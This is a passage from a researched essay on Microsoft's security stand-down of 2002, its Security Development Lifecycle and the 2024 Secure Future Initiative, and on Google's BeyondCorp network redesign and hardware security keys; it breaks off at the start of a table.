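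The safest figure for how many people stopped work during the halt is 8,500, which Gates and Lipner both gave. Press reports from before the halt mentioned 7,000 programmers. In April 2003 Microsoft gave a figure of more than 11,000 Windows engineers, but that probably combines the 8,500 with several thousand engineers elsewhere in the company who, Gates had written, also received training.

Gates put the cost of the halt at over $100 million in July 2002, and six months later gave a figure of over $200 million. The second figure covers all of Microsoft's work on Windows security in 2002, so the two are compatible. Lipner thought $100 million was "probably on the low end". He was probably right, because he also estimated that the effort took 1,400 to 1,500 years of work, and $100 million would cover only about $70,000 per engineer per year. Microsoft could afford either amount. eWeek's *Microsoft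 Shelled Out Millions on Security* compared the $100 million with the company's latest quarterly profit of more than $1.5 billion.

### Putting off the next Windows

The 2002 reviews mainly improved products Microsoft had not yet released. Customers would have to upgrade to get the full benefit, and in 2003 two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, spread through software already in use.

Microsoft responded with Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP. Todd Wanke, who led the project, expected it to take three months. He recalled in an interview for *Programming Windows*, a history series on the news site Thurrott, that the first plan was just to turn on XP's firewall and ship the update. The project grew after a series of meetings with almost every Windows executive. Microsoft finished it in August 2004, more than a year after starting. The update included a rebuilt firewall, a security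 dashboard and controls on pop-ups and downloads.

According to Microsoft's *Here's why SP2 is such an important update for Windows XP*, the company moved many of its best programmers from other projects to Service Pack 2. One of those projects was Longhorn, the next version of Windows. MCPmag's *Springboard Upends the Microsoft Roadmap* (2004) reported that Microsoft had delayed Longhorn to 2006 because it needed developers for Service Pack 2. An update for Windows Server 2003 also fell more than a year behind.

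Service Pack 2 may not explain the whole delay. Longhorn had already slipped from 2004 to 2005, and the *Programming Windows* chapter on the update describes Longhorn's development as creeping along with no end in sight. Blaming security work would have been less embarrassing for Microsoft than admitting that the project was in trouble.

Even so, the decision is better evidence of changed priorities than the memo, because Microsoft moved scarce staff from a product it wanted to sell to a free update. According to the same chapter, the update was big enough to release as a new version of Windows, but Jim Allchin, the head of Windows, chose to make it free.

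### "Do security"

Nadella emailed his own rule to all staff on 3 May 2024. Gates had weighed security against features, but Nadella told staff to choose security over any other priority, such as releasing new features or continuing to support old systems. On paper, this rule would have settled the 2021 decision about signing keys.

In December 2024, Charlie Bell, Microsoft's head of security, told investors that Nadella had delivered the message in person to the company's corporate vice presidents. When someone in the audience began to ask "Well, what about...", Nadella repeated that security came first (Microsoft, *Barclays Global Tech Conference*, 2024).

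The Board had given Microsoft more concrete advice, which was to consider putting feature work second and to have teams deal with security risks before deploying any new feature. It quoted Gates's memo at length and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos".

Microsoft adopted the principle but did not order a general pause in feature work. In a chart that matched its plans to the Board's recommendations, Microsoft (2024) listed a mandate from the chief executive and other leaders, with weekly oversight. In his email, Nadella left managers to work out how much feature work to give up.

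### Recall as a test of the rule

On 20 May 2024, seventeen days after Nadella's email, Microsoft announced Recall. The feature would take frequent screenshots on a new line of PCs so that users could search for anything they had seen. Microsoft planned to release it on 18 June, switched on by default.

Security researchers who tried early versions of Recall, including former Microsoft employee Kevin Beaumont, found that it stored the text from its screenshots in a database that malware running under the user's account could read. A thief who got into the PC could therefore collect months of someone's messages and browsing at once.

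On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. It also added encryption and required users to prove who they were before opening Recall. Six days later it postponed the release, and the feature did not become generally available until April 2025.

So Microsoft did put security first, even though Recall was a main selling point of the new PCs, but only after outsiders objected. Nadella had promised in his email that protections would be on by default and need no extra effort from users, and the version of Recall that Microsoft first announced did not meet that promise. If Microsoft had asked what Howard's team asked in 2002, whether 90 per cent of users would use the feature, it would probably have kept Recall off by default from the start.

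Microsoft has not disclosed whether any of its engineers raised the problem before the announcement. If one did and was overruled, managers ignored the rule. The rule only helps people who have already noticed a conflict, so it had no effect if nobody raised the problem.

### How much work went into each programme

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), a progress report from April of that year, put the effort on SFI so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. Microsoft called it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Multiplying people by time gives a rough comparison with 2002:

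| | People | Time | Engineer-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows stand-down, usual figures | 8,500 | 2 months | about 1,400 |
| Windows stand-down, highest Microsoft figures | 11,000 | 10 weeks | about 2,100 |
| SFI, to April 2025 | equivalent of 34,000 | 11 months | about 31,000 |

The 2002 and SFI figures for work aren't comparable, though the SFI figure is some 15 to 22 times as large. The 2002 figure covers one division for about two months and leaves out the halts in .NET, Office and the other products, as well as all the repairs that Windows engineers made after they returned to normal work. The SFI figure covers the whole company over roughly 17 months.

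Microsoft also didn't explain in its progress report what counted as SFI work. Replacing an old system might count in full even if the company would have replaced it anyway. And "equivalent" could mean many more people each spending part of their week on security.

The 2002 figure is a fair measure of the feature work Microsoft gave up, because it counts people who had stopped their other work. The SFI figure can't show this, since a company that hired enough people could report 31,000 engineer-years of security work without delaying any features.

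### Halting or working continuously

Thurrott rejected Microsoft's "largest" claim in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, published in September 2024, because the company had not halted development of its main products as it had in 2002. The lack of a halt is weak evidence about the programme's size, since a short halt can involve less work than a long programme without one, but it is better evidence about Microsoft's commitment.

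A halt also has the practical advantage that no manager falls behind colleagues by taking part, because everyone has stopped. In a continuous programme, each team has to weigh security against its own deadlines every week, and unglamorous jobs can be put off every time. One such job was automating the replacement of Microsoft's consumer signing keys, which was still unfinished when Storm-0558 struck.

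The case for continuous security work is strongest at a company that runs its own services. Windows had a release date in 2002, and any flaw that shipped would stay on customers' machines until they installed a patch, so it made sense to stop and look for flaws before release. A cloud service changes all the time and has no single release to delay. Bell told investors that Microsoft could patch its cloud within hours, while customers who ran their own servers might take months.

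Bell also expected SFI to "go on forever", because Microsoft would keep applying what it learned to its older systems. One such change was the move to managed identity, in which a central team runs the code that checks who is logging in to an application. Product teams had once written their own versions, each of which could contain its own mistakes. Replacing them all takes far longer than a company could pause its other work.

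SFI has produced results this way. By September 2024, ten months after the programme began, Microsoft had moved its signing keys into dedicated security hardware and automated their replacement. But these results are hard to credit to the method alone, because by then Microsoft had also faced the Board's report and a congressional hearing.

The people who ran the 2002 halt did not think a halt was enough either. "If we did February and February alone, the initiative would fizzle out", Howard told Lemos, and Microsoft later turned the work into a permanent process, the SDL. *Musings* (2020), in ;login:, was harsher, saying of the halt, "It didn't work". It accepted that worms had become less of a problem but objected that customers still had to install patches frequently. Ending frequent patching is a lot to expect from two months of work, and Lipner had warned in 2002 that making computing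 trustworthy would probably take a decade.

In 2002, Microsoft halted its product groups at different times rather than all at once, and the .NET team stopped until it met a standard. A cloud company could do the same with the team behind its login system, pausing new features until a particular repair is finished while keeping enough people on to run the service. In 2021, such a pause might have given Microsoft time to automate the replacement of its consumer keys.

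## Turning a campaign into a permanent process

During the halts of 2002, Microsoft's teams did in a few weeks the work they should have spread over a product's whole development. Microsoft could not stop its product groups for every release, so over the next two years it turned the same tasks into standing rules, called the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL).

### From the halts to a mandate

Late in 2002, Lipner's group began adding a last check before release, done by people outside the product team. Microsoft called it the Final Security Review and tried it first on Windows Server 2003. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) reports that the review significantly changed that product's default settings. Howard told Network World Fusion that security work had delayed Windows Server 2003 by nine months.

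In 2004 the group asked Microsoft's senior leaders to make the process mandatory. Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that the meeting ended early because Ballmer declared that Microsoft would adopt the process and closed the discussion. The rules took effect on 1 July 2004, almost two and a half years after Gates's memo.

The rules applied to any software that handled personal or sensitive information, ran in an organisation or connected to a network. Howard estimated that this covered about 90 per cent of the products Microsoft shipped, according to *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005). The exceptions were programs such as offline games for young children, and even those were not allowed to weaken Windows security.

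Lipner recalled in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that his group kept the first set of mandates small. Product teams worked in different ways, and the group wanted to require only "the things we knew would work". It knew what worked because it had already tried these measures on real products. Because Microsoft had more than 30,000 people in development roles, Lipner advised whoever took over his job to give them all a new task only if it would make a difference.

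### One feature through six phases

Suppose a Windows team wants to add a service that lets other computers find a shared printer. The service would be on by default, accept messages from any computer without a login, and have full control of the machine. Lipner and Howard divided the SDL into six phases, and Microsoft's later guides added numbers and deadlines.

In the requirements phase, the team asks the central security team for an adviser, whom Microsoft called a "security buddy". The adviser stays with the project until release, tells the team which security checks it must pass, and warns its managers if the work falls behind. Someone outside the team therefore learns about the open network connection while the plan is still easy to change.

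The team then draws up a threat model as part of the design. One threat to the printer service is that a stranger could take over the whole machine by sending a malformed message. Howard explained in CODE Magazine's *Threat Modeling* that Microsoft did not consider a design complete without a threat model. Microsoft's design-phase guide, *Phase 2*, required at least one developer, one tester and one program manager to approve the threat model.

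The team also has to record the service's attack surface, the parts that outsiders can reach. Howard's *How Do They Do It?* lists what makes an attack surface larger, including code that is on by default, access from the whole internet, access without a login and administrator rights. The printer service has all of these. Lipner and Howard wanted a feature to be on by default only if the vast majority of users need it, so the team would normally have to ship this one switched off. The team could also require a login, limit the service to the local network and remove most of its rights. Someone would have to justify any later change that enlarged the attack surface.

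When developers submit their code in the implementation phase, automatic tools scan it for known kinds of mistakes without running it, which is called static analysis. For Windows Vista, according to Microsoft's *Code Scanning Tools Do Not Make Software Secure*, the system rejected any code in which the tools found a problem until the developer fixed it. Microsoft also banned new code from using certain old functions, including some that copy text without checking that it fits, which is the kind of mistake Code Red exploited.

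Testers also fuzz the service, feeding it deliberately damaged input to see whether it fails. Microsoft's *Phase 4* required network code to handle 100,000 malformed packets without an error.

Once the service works and outside users are trying it, the verification phase begins and the team holds its own security push, a smaller version of the 2002 halt. The timing was originally an accident, because Windows Server 2003 was at this stage when the halt began. Microsoft kept it because reviewers could then examine the finished code, including old code that nobody had changed for this release. For the printer service, that would include any older networking code it relied on. Later guidance suggested about three weeks for finding flaws, with time afterwards to fix them.

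The central security team carries out the Final Security Review in the months before release. The product team first answers a questionnaire, which covers, for example, whether the service accepts connections without a login and why any of its code needs full system rights. If the product team had kept its original plan, it would have to defend that plan at this review, when changing it would take the most work. Reviewers also re-examine bugs that the product team dismissed as harmless and check for flaws that others have found in similar products. If the product is a major one, they try to break into it. Lipner and Howard advised that if reviewers found many flaws, the product team should fix them and also return to the phase that should have caught them.

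The last phase, support, starts after release. If someone reports a flaw in the printer service, Microsoft fixes it and searches the surrounding code for similar ones, which Lipner described to eWeek as "a mini security push". Staff then write up how the flaw arose and which test or tool could have found it. Microsoft used these reports to revise the SDL every January and July.

Microsoft might also decide that the feature is no longer worth the risk. Windows once had a service called Alerter, which displayed pop-up messages about print jobs on other people's screens. Spammers started using it, so Microsoft switched it off by default in Windows XP Service Pack 2 and removed it from Windows Vista, as Howard recounted in *Trustworthy Computing*.

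### Who could stop a release

Product teams could not release software without involving the central security team. Hensing explained in *Behind The Scenes* that each team had to register its upcoming releases and that no release could ship without passing the Final Security Review. When a team doubted that a flaw was serious, the central team's testers sometimes built and demonstrated a working attack.

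The adviser could approve the release, approve it with exceptions or refuse. Microsoft's *Phase 5* required a team that could not agree with its adviser to fix the problem or take the dispute to higher management. If they took it to management, the team and the adviser wrote a joint report on the risk and the business reason for accepting it. The report went to the executive in charge of that part of the business and to the one responsible for security and privacy across the company. Executives could overrule the adviser, but the guide does not specify what happened if the two disagreed with each other.

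The written report was a useful feature, because executives who accepted a risk could not later claim that nobody had told them.

It is less clear how strict the review was in practice. In the same guide, Microsoft banned any release with a known vulnerability, even one of low severity, yet allowed teams to log unresolved security issues and fix them in the next version. If a team falsely claimed that its product was exempt or had already passed, the team failed at once and the matter went to executives. The guide does not record how often advisers blocked a release or executives overruled them, which would be the best evidence of how much power advisers had.

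Microsoft also enforced training through the management hierarchy. Everyone who developed software had to take a security course each year, and Howard told Naraine that "we track it all the way up to the vice presidents". This made it hard for a department to skip the training, though attendance records don't measure whether people used what they learned. Lipner and Howard thought live classes worked best when a whole team took them just before a security push, because everyone then practised what they had learned together.

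### What the bulletin counts show

Microsoft measured its progress by counting security bulletins, the notices it publishes when it fixes flaws. In early 2004, Microsoft reported large falls for three products:

| Product | Before | After | What Microsoft counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server | 40 | 9 | Bulletins rated critical or important in the first 320 days of Windows 2000 Server and of Windows Server 2003 |
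| SQL Server 2000, a database | 13 | 3 | Bulletins in the 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 |
| Exchange 2000, a mail server | 7 | 1 | Bulletins in the 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 |

All three comparisons date from before the SDL became compulsory. Windows Server 2003 went through most of the later process, and the SQL Server and Exchange teams each held a security push, so the figures are better evidence for the 2002 campaign than for the permanent process that followed.

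Microsoft's web server, IIS, also improved. The company issued only one security bulletin for the new version in its first two years, and it concerned a component that was not installed by default.

Later figures were less impressive for Windows. Naraine reported 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, without giving the period. That is a fall of 61 per cent, compared with 78 per cent in the first count. Howard estimated that products that followed the SDL had 50 to 60 per cent fewer security defects. The SQL Server result held up better. Hensing counted only three bulletins in the 27 months after the service pack, against 16 in the 24 months before it.

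Lipner and Howard called conclusive claims "premature", and several facts support their caution. Microsoft decided what went into each bulletin and how serious it was. It had no formal severity ratings when Windows 2000 came out, so it rated those bulletins later. One bulletin can also cover several flaws. In September 2003, for example, Microsoft released a single patch for three flaws in the same Windows service, according to eWeek's *Three New Critical RPC Flaws Found*.

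Safer default settings also affect the counts. A flaw in a feature that is switched off by default threatens fewer people, so Microsoft may give it a lower rating. Customers are safer, but the developers haven't necessarily made fewer mistakes.

The number of people looking for flaws may also have changed. A new server product has few users in its first year, so looking for flaws in it is less rewarding. Lipner told eWeek that the SDL had "driven security researchers to look elsewhere". He meant this as praise, but if researchers did move on, some of the fall in bulletins came from fewer people looking.

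The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons each follow one product over time, which is an advantage. But researchers may have found the easiest flaws first, and a team is most likely to hold a push after an unusually bad period, when the numbers would probably have improved anyway. The Exchange figures are also very small.

Even so, luck and relabelling are unlikely to fully explain the drop from 40 serious bulletins to 9, or from 13 to 3. Microsoft's products probably became more secure, though the exact percentages don't mean much.

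### Evidence from outside Microsoft

Petreley (2004), in *Security Report*, compared the 40 most recent patches for Windows Server 2003 with those for Red Hat's version of Linux. By Microsoft's ratings, 38 per cent of the Windows patches fixed critical flaws, compared with 10 per cent for Red Hat. Petreley argued that Linux was safer, but his comparison cannot show whether the SDL improved Windows because it includes no earlier version of Windows. He also objected to judging security by any single number, and that objection applies equally to Microsoft's bulletin counts.

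Dan Kaminsky, an independent security researcher, ran a fairer test by fuzzing several versions of Office. According to Lipner in *A Decade of SDL*, Kaminsky found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and 7 potential ones in Office 2010. Because he searched both versions by the same method, a change in researchers' attention cannot explain the difference.

This still doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the SDL. Office changed in many other ways over those years, and Microsoft had been fuzzing its products, so they should have done well in a fuzzing test. The figures also come from Lipner, who told Infosecurity Magazine that the number for Office 2003 was "almost a hundred".

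The ideal study would compare teams that used the SDL with similar teams that did not, over the same period. Microsoft's mandate made that difficult, because most of the exempt products were too simple or too isolated to compare with Windows or Office.

### The flaw that survived the stand-down

Two worms tested Microsoft's work in 2003. Slammer struck on 25 January through a flaw in SQL Server that Microsoft had already patched. *A look at the MS-SQL worm* (Self, 2003) reproduces messages in which one administrator urged others to block the network port the worm used, and another was amazed that anyone had connected a database directly to the internet. eWeek reported that administrators took some of the blame for Slammer because they had not patched their systems, but that after the second worm, Blaster, people blamed Microsoft.

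Blaster appeared on 11 August, less than four months after Microsoft released Windows Server 2003. Errata Security (2013) estimated that it infected well over 10 million machines and dismissed estimates as low as 100,000, because the US Defense Department alone had more infections than that.

The worm used a buffer overflow in the part of Windows that handles remote procedure calls (RPC), which let a program on one computer run a function on another. Microsoft (2003) rated the flaw critical in Windows Server 2003. The vulnerable service was on by default in every version of Windows. Researchers outside Microsoft had found the flaw, but the stand-down's training, threat models and code reviews had missed it, as had the first Final Security Review.

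Blaster nevertheless failed to infect Windows Server 2003. Microsoft's *Why Blaster did not infect Windows Server 2003* explains that the company had built the product with a compiler option called /GS, which places a check value in memory next to the stored address from which the program continues after a function ends. An overflow that reaches the address overwrites the check value first. The program detects the change and shuts down before it can run the attacker's code. Blaster could therefore crash the service on Windows Server 2003 but not take over the machine.

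Something similar happened with another worm, Sasser, which exploited a flaw in the Windows login system through a connection that anyone could reach on Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Windows Server 2003 had the same flaw, but Microsoft had restricted the connection to the machine's own administrators. According to Microsoft's *Why Sasser did not infect Windows Server 2003*, an attacker would have needed administrator rights to start the attack.

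In both cases the reviewers missed the flaw and a second defence stopped the worm. Microsoft counted a bulletin against Windows Server 2003 whether or not the worm could infect it, so the bulletin counts may understate how much safer customers were.

Within a month of Blaster, Microsoft patched two more critical buffer overflows in the same RPC service, and both affected Windows Server 2003. That year, a contributor to USENIX argued that Microsoft's problem was old code shared by many versions of Windows.

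Howard came to a similar view five years into Trustworthy Computing. The 2002 reviews had started with the most exposed code, but he now wrote that the age of the code was the best single guide to where flaws would be, and that a security push was mainly meant to make teams look at old code. Older code was written when developers knew less about security and attackers used different methods.

A better order of review might still have missed the Blaster flaw. The RPC code was old and exposed, so either rule should have put it near the top. Reviewers may have read it and not noticed the mistake. Fuzzing helps because it does not depend on a reviewer spotting the error. Lipner and Howard described a heavy emphasis on fuzzing as a recent addition to the SDL, and Microsoft later required teams to fuzz every RPC connection in their products.

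### What the SDL's authors thought worked best

Lipner and Howard reported that the central security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL. It helped teams decide where to look during reviews and tests, and it prevented some flaws that would never have appeared in a bug count. The security team ranked penetration testing much lower, using it to judge whether a product was ready and relying on the earlier phases to find and remove flaws.

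They acknowledged that this ranking rested on opinion and anecdote. Howard later refused to rank the parts. When people asked him which was most important, he answered "everything", because Microsoft would have cut any part that proved useless. This argument is weak because he and Lipner had written in 2005 that Microsoft had not yet removed anything.

Judging by the Blaster and Sasser worms, defences that still work after a mistake seem to deserve more weight. Compiler options and restricted connections protect against flaws nobody has found, and developers don't have to remember them each time. Threat modelling may still deserve some credit, because teams can use it to decide which connections to restrict.

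Howard also wanted the SDL to rely as little as possible on people's memory. Anyone who proposed an addition to it had to include a way to automate that addition. But he did not think tools could replace trained staff, because scanners miss many flaws and rarely detect design errors, such as a missing login check.

### When software stopped having release dates

The original SDL suited products that came out every two or three years. In 2024, Microsoft noted that teams now ship cloud services daily or several times a day. A Final Security Review that could take up to six weeks no longer clearly fit that schedule.

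Microsoft had already adapted the rules for teams that released often. These teams could spread the SDL's tasks over several releases, but Microsoft's *Appendix T* allowed no requirement to go undone for more than six months without an exception. This let teams keep releasing often, but it also meant a service could run for months before its developers completed some of the checks.

A larger problem was that the SDL mostly governed how teams built software, while the safety of a cloud service also depends on how staff run it. In its 2012 design guidance, Microsoft told teams to limit the lifetime of some types of key. A reviewer could confirm that a design did this, but could not ensure that staff would still be replacing the keys years later. The SDL also had little bearing on whether a newly acquired company's laptop should connect to the corporate network, or how long to keep logs.

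The missing key check that let Storm-0558 into government mail was closer to what the SDL was meant to catch. Microsoft's 2012 guides recommended that teams whose products depended on each other review the connection together, and that testers of online services try using security tokens where they should not work. Either step might have exposed the flaw, but both were optional, so a team could pass its review without doing them. If the mail team ran these checks when it changed its system in 2022, they did not reveal the flaw.

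Microsoft has since added operational checks to its reviews. According to Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment*, reviewers now confirm that each new online service is connected to round-the-clock security monitoring. Because this check applies to new services, it would not have covered the old consumer login system.

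## Rebuilding internal access at Google

The SDL did little to limit what an intruder could reach inside Microsoft. Google worked on that problem after Operation Aurora, mainly by changing the systems its staff used.

Google staff described BeyondCorp in a series of papers in ;login:, a magazine of the computing association USENIX, mostly between 2014 and 2018. The papers are fairly open about what went wrong, though all the figures come from Google.

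### The parts of BeyondCorp

Before BeyondCorp, a computer in a Google office could connect directly to the company's internal applications. Staff elsewhere used a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that puts a remote computer on the internal network. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) explained that Google wanted to remove this privileged network and put its internal applications on the internet. Anyone could then find an application's address, but only an approved person on an approved device could open it.

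The new system had six main parts:

- **Device inventory:** a database of the computers and phones that Google manages, with each one's owner, software version and latest security scan.
- **Device certificate:** a digital identity card that Google installs on each computer. It points to the computer's record in the inventory and grants no access by itself.
- **Single sign-on:** one login page for all internal applications. It checks the user's password and second factor, such as a code or hardware key, and issues a short-lived token.
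- **Trust tiers:** levels of trust that software assigns to each device and updates as the device's condition changes. Every application has a minimum tier.
- **Access control engine:** the software that compares each request with the rules for the application.
- **Access proxy:** the gateway in front of the applications. It blocks any request that fails the engine's checks and keeps a log.

Google still ran networks in its offices, but a laptop there now joined one with little more access than a coffee shop's wifi.

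*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of rules in the engine. Some covered a single application, and the team that ran it wrote them. Others, such as a ban on submitting source code from a low-tier device, covered the whole company.

Google could change a company-wide rule quickly. To deal with a flaw in plugins that came with its Chrome browser, it added a rule that sent anyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions. The rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes, and the number of vulnerable browsers soon dropped. People had to update before they could get on with their work, so Google didn't have to rely on each person to act promptly on an email.

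### One request with three outcomes

Ward and Beyer trace a request to the tool that Google's engineers use to review one another's code. Suppose an engineer opens it on a Google laptop in a coffee shop:

1. The laptop connects to the access proxy and presents its certificate.
2. The proxy finds no login token, so it sends the engineer to the single sign-on page.
3. The engineer enters a password and second factor, receives a token and returns to the proxy.
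4. The access control engine checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level.
5. If all the checks succeed, the proxy passes the request to the tool.

The engine repeats these checks on every later request, so Google can withdraw access during a session. An engineer in a Google office goes through the same steps.

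Suppose a thief has the engineer's password and tricks the engineer into revealing a one-time code for the second factor. A request from the thief's computer still fails at the fourth step, because that computer has no Google certificate and isn't in the inventory.

This check would also have made it harder to enter a network by copying and reusing an engineer's login token, as Storm-0558 did at Microsoft in 2021. At Google, the thief would also need the laptop's certificate. Cittadini and colleagues explain that nobody can copy a certificate's secret key to another machine if the laptop keeps the key in a security chip.

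But the Microsoft engineer's laptop was already compromised when Microsoft let it onto the network. If Google had enrolled a laptop like that without noticing the compromise, an attacker using it would have looked like the engineer. BeyondCorp would have limited the attacker to the applications the engineer could open.

In the third case, the engineer's laptop is missing a security patch. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) gives a few business days as a typical deadline for installing an update to keep a high tier. After that, the laptop might drop to a middle tier, where the engineer could still open some business applications but not the code review tool, which requires the highest tier. If the missing patch is critical, the laptop can connect only to services that help repair it.

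A laptop needed new software to become trusted, but the software store was a sensitive system that only trusted laptops could access. *BeyondCorp* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google got around this by adding a status, Identified, for devices that are in the inventory but not trusted. Such a device can download only what it needs to become trusted.

People also had to understand why they had lost access. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 2017 the proxy was returning about 12 million "access denied" pages a day. That is well over 100 for each Google employee, so most probably came from automatic retries by programs. An experienced engineer could need several minutes to trace the cause of a single refusal. Google built a website that repeated the failed request, identified the rule that had blocked it and showed the user in plain language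 how to fix the problem. The site hid some details when the user or device had a low trust level, because those details would also help an attacker.

### Moving the company to the new network

Google built the new, restricted network in its final form and moved devices onto it in stages. According to *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017), tightening the old network one application at a time would have been hard to coordinate and more likely to interrupt people's work.

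Google first needed an accurate inventory of its devices. Staff mistyped serial numbers, and repair technicians moved parts between machines, so one record could describe two laptops. Different systems also identified the same laptop differently, for example by its asset tag, hard drive or network address. These errors mattered much more once access depended on the inventory. Osborn and colleagues warn that bad data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications. Google added automatic checks on data entry and monitored artificial records to make sure the system still gave them the right tier. The cleaner inventory also helped raise the share of devices with the latest security patches.

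Meanwhile, Google installed certificates on its computers and upgraded its office networks to check them. This took years, and connecting those networks to the trust tiers took several more.

Google next had to find out what the new network would break. It sampled the traffic on its internal network and put a simulator on employees' computers that recorded every connection the new network would block, but let it through. This turned up surprises, such as services that were still running after Google had supposedly shut them down. It also showed which teams relied on old file-sharing methods that lacked strong encryption, so Google could start replacing those methods early.

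Google then moved the people whose work was already compatible with the new network. A device qualified for the next stage if more than 99.99 per cent of its traffic over 30 days would have worked on that network. The simulator then began blocking traffic that would not have worked, though users could switch the blocking off if it got in their way. After 30 successful days at this stage, the device was ready to move.

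Cittadini and colleagues report that most teams running internal applications saw the proxy as the fastest way to keep them available, because Google was steadily reducing direct network access. Google let each team write its own proxy settings, which cut setup time to minutes. Once the web applications were behind the proxy, an automatic process moved more than half of Google's devices within a year.

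The drawback of this approach was that new computers started on the old network, where people could keep creating work that depended on it. So once Google had dealt with the most common problems, it changed the default and moved everyone off the old network, site by site, except people whose jobs needed an incompatible application.

The VPN was harder to retire than Google expected. Many new employees had always used a VPN in earlier jobs and kept asking for one. Google's engineers had assumed they would try an internal application from home and find that it worked without one. Google began covering remote access in new employees' orientation. It also monitored VPN use and warned anyone who went 45 days without using a service that needed the VPN. Those people lost VPN access 30 days later unless they had used such a service in the meantime.

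Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp accounted for 0.8 per cent of the issues reaching Google's technical support at first and 0.3 per cent by 2017. They also found that it caused 30 per cent fewer support issues than similar company-wide changes at Google. These are good results for a change that affected almost everyone, although they don't include the many problems users could fix themselves.

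Google also had to take care in how much it told people about the changes. If it told them too little, they were confused and called support. Osborn and colleagues found that if it warned them too much, those who disliked change overestimated the effect on them and asked for exemptions they didn't need.

### Exceptions and fading support

Some applications could not work through the proxy. Many were desktop programs from other companies, such as design software that relied on shared files. Google built encrypted tunnels for some of them and gave others temporary exceptions. In 2016, Osborn and colleagues wrote that each exception had an owner and an expiry date, and that Google's software enforced both.

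Seven years later, *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) described a much looser system. Full-time employees could give themselves an exception by choosing from a list of known problems, and support teams could ask for new categories. Google had also left a few holes in the new network for everyone, including direct connections to printers. These holes lasted longer than planned, and often no single executive was responsible for them. Gonçalves and colleagues recommended that exceptions should at least expire and require renewal, which suggests that many had been granted indefinitely.

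The underlying problem was that managers lost interest after the main migration succeeded. Google underfunded work on the remaining cases and shut down the data analysis it had used to find incompatible work. The number of people with exceptions grew, in groups of dozens to thousands, and the BeyondCorp team knew less and less about what these people needed. Some of them did critical work, such as financial operations and physical security.

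The old network existed only in Google's offices, so people who depended on it needed another way to work from home during the pandemic. In 2020 and 2021, many of them moved to the VPN, which Google had been trying to retire. This was a compromise, but it let Google specify which traffic each group could send. Google could then remove those people from the old network, as long as they kept using the VPN in the office.

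To finish the job, Google assembled a team of security engineers, support specialists and programme managers. The team gave each group a deadline months ahead and a way to appeal to senior managers if it had more urgent work. The appeals were also a way to find teams to take on applications that nobody was responsible for. By June 2023 Google had moved its staff off the privileged network, though some still used the VPN. Hunter King, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, had spent seven years as a lead engineer on BeyondCorp by 2018, so the work was under way by about 2011 and lasted at least 12 years.

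Google has not published what BeyondCorp cost or which executive approved the money. Peck and colleagues mention only a director who made policy decisions and a programme manager who coordinated a team from many departments. They advise other companies to get active support from top managers before starting. Gonçalves and colleagues add that no single executive could complete the last part because the remaining users were spread across so many departments.

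BeyondCorp probably kept its support as long as it did because staff liked no longer having to start a VPN to work from home. Peck and colleagues roughly estimated that the time saved easily outweighed the cost of the whole programme. The last few applications offered most people no such benefit, which may be why managers stopped pushing.

### Hardware keys for every employee

BeyondCorp did not depend on any particular second factor. Google's staff originally used one-time codes, which Google later replaced with hardware security keys.

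*Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, explains that each key creates a separate pair of secret and public numbers for every website and uses a pair only at the address where the user registered it. Employees therefore don't have to notice that a site is fake. The user also has to touch the key.

Lang and colleagues studied the switch from codes to keys among more than 50,000 Google employees. In the period they examined, 3 per cent of logins with codes failed, compared with none of the logins with keys. Support requests per user rose slightly as the keys spread and then fell, and users made more requests about codes than about keys throughout. The support department estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year.

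Keys were also faster. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that they cut average login time by nearly two-thirds compared with codes sent by text message. Most Google employees had been using a USB device that typed the code for them, so that figure isn't a good measure of the time they saved. They still saved some, partly because most received a tiny key that stayed in the laptop and needed only a touch.

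People most often quote Google's statement to KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that it had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers since implementing security keys". Google then had more than 85,000 employees. This is impressive, but Google would not have counted a takeover that nobody noticed. It also didn't disclose how many accounts attackers had taken over when staff used codes, so outsiders can't calculate the improvement.

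It also isn't clear what period the statement covers. KrebsOnSecurity dated the company-wide requirement to early 2017, about 18 months before the statement, but Lang and colleagues show that the vast majority of staff had already switched by late 2015. The best evidence that keys prevent phishing is still how they work.

### Tokens and production code

Security keys don't protect against forged tokens, and the Aurora attackers had looked for information that would help them forge tokens. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google responded by redesigning its login system to record each token in a database when issuing it, as far as possible. Google rejects a forged token even if its signature is valid, because the token isn't in the database. Google also automated signing key rotation where it could.

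Google describes a related protection in a June 2024 overview of its infrastructure. When a user opens Gmail, Gmail sends the user's login token to a central identity service, which checks it and returns a short-lived ticket for that user. If Gmail then needs the user's address book, it sends the ticket to the contacts service, which can limit its reply to that user's contacts.

One team writes the access check for all products, so the developers of a mail service cannot leave part of it out, as Microsoft's developers did with Exchange Online. But a fault in the central service could affect every product at once.

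Google also controls what code can run on its production systems, which serve its users. When someone deploys a service on Borg, the system that runs Google's services, a check called Binary Authorization for Borg confirms that the program came from source code that another person had reviewed. An intruder who takes over an engineer's account therefore can't put a back door into Gmail without another person reviewing the code. The same check applies to dishonest employees and to honest ones who are rushing. Google applies a similar two-person rule to some sensitive actions by administrators.

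Each measure blocks a different step in an attack:

| What the attacker tries | What blocks it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
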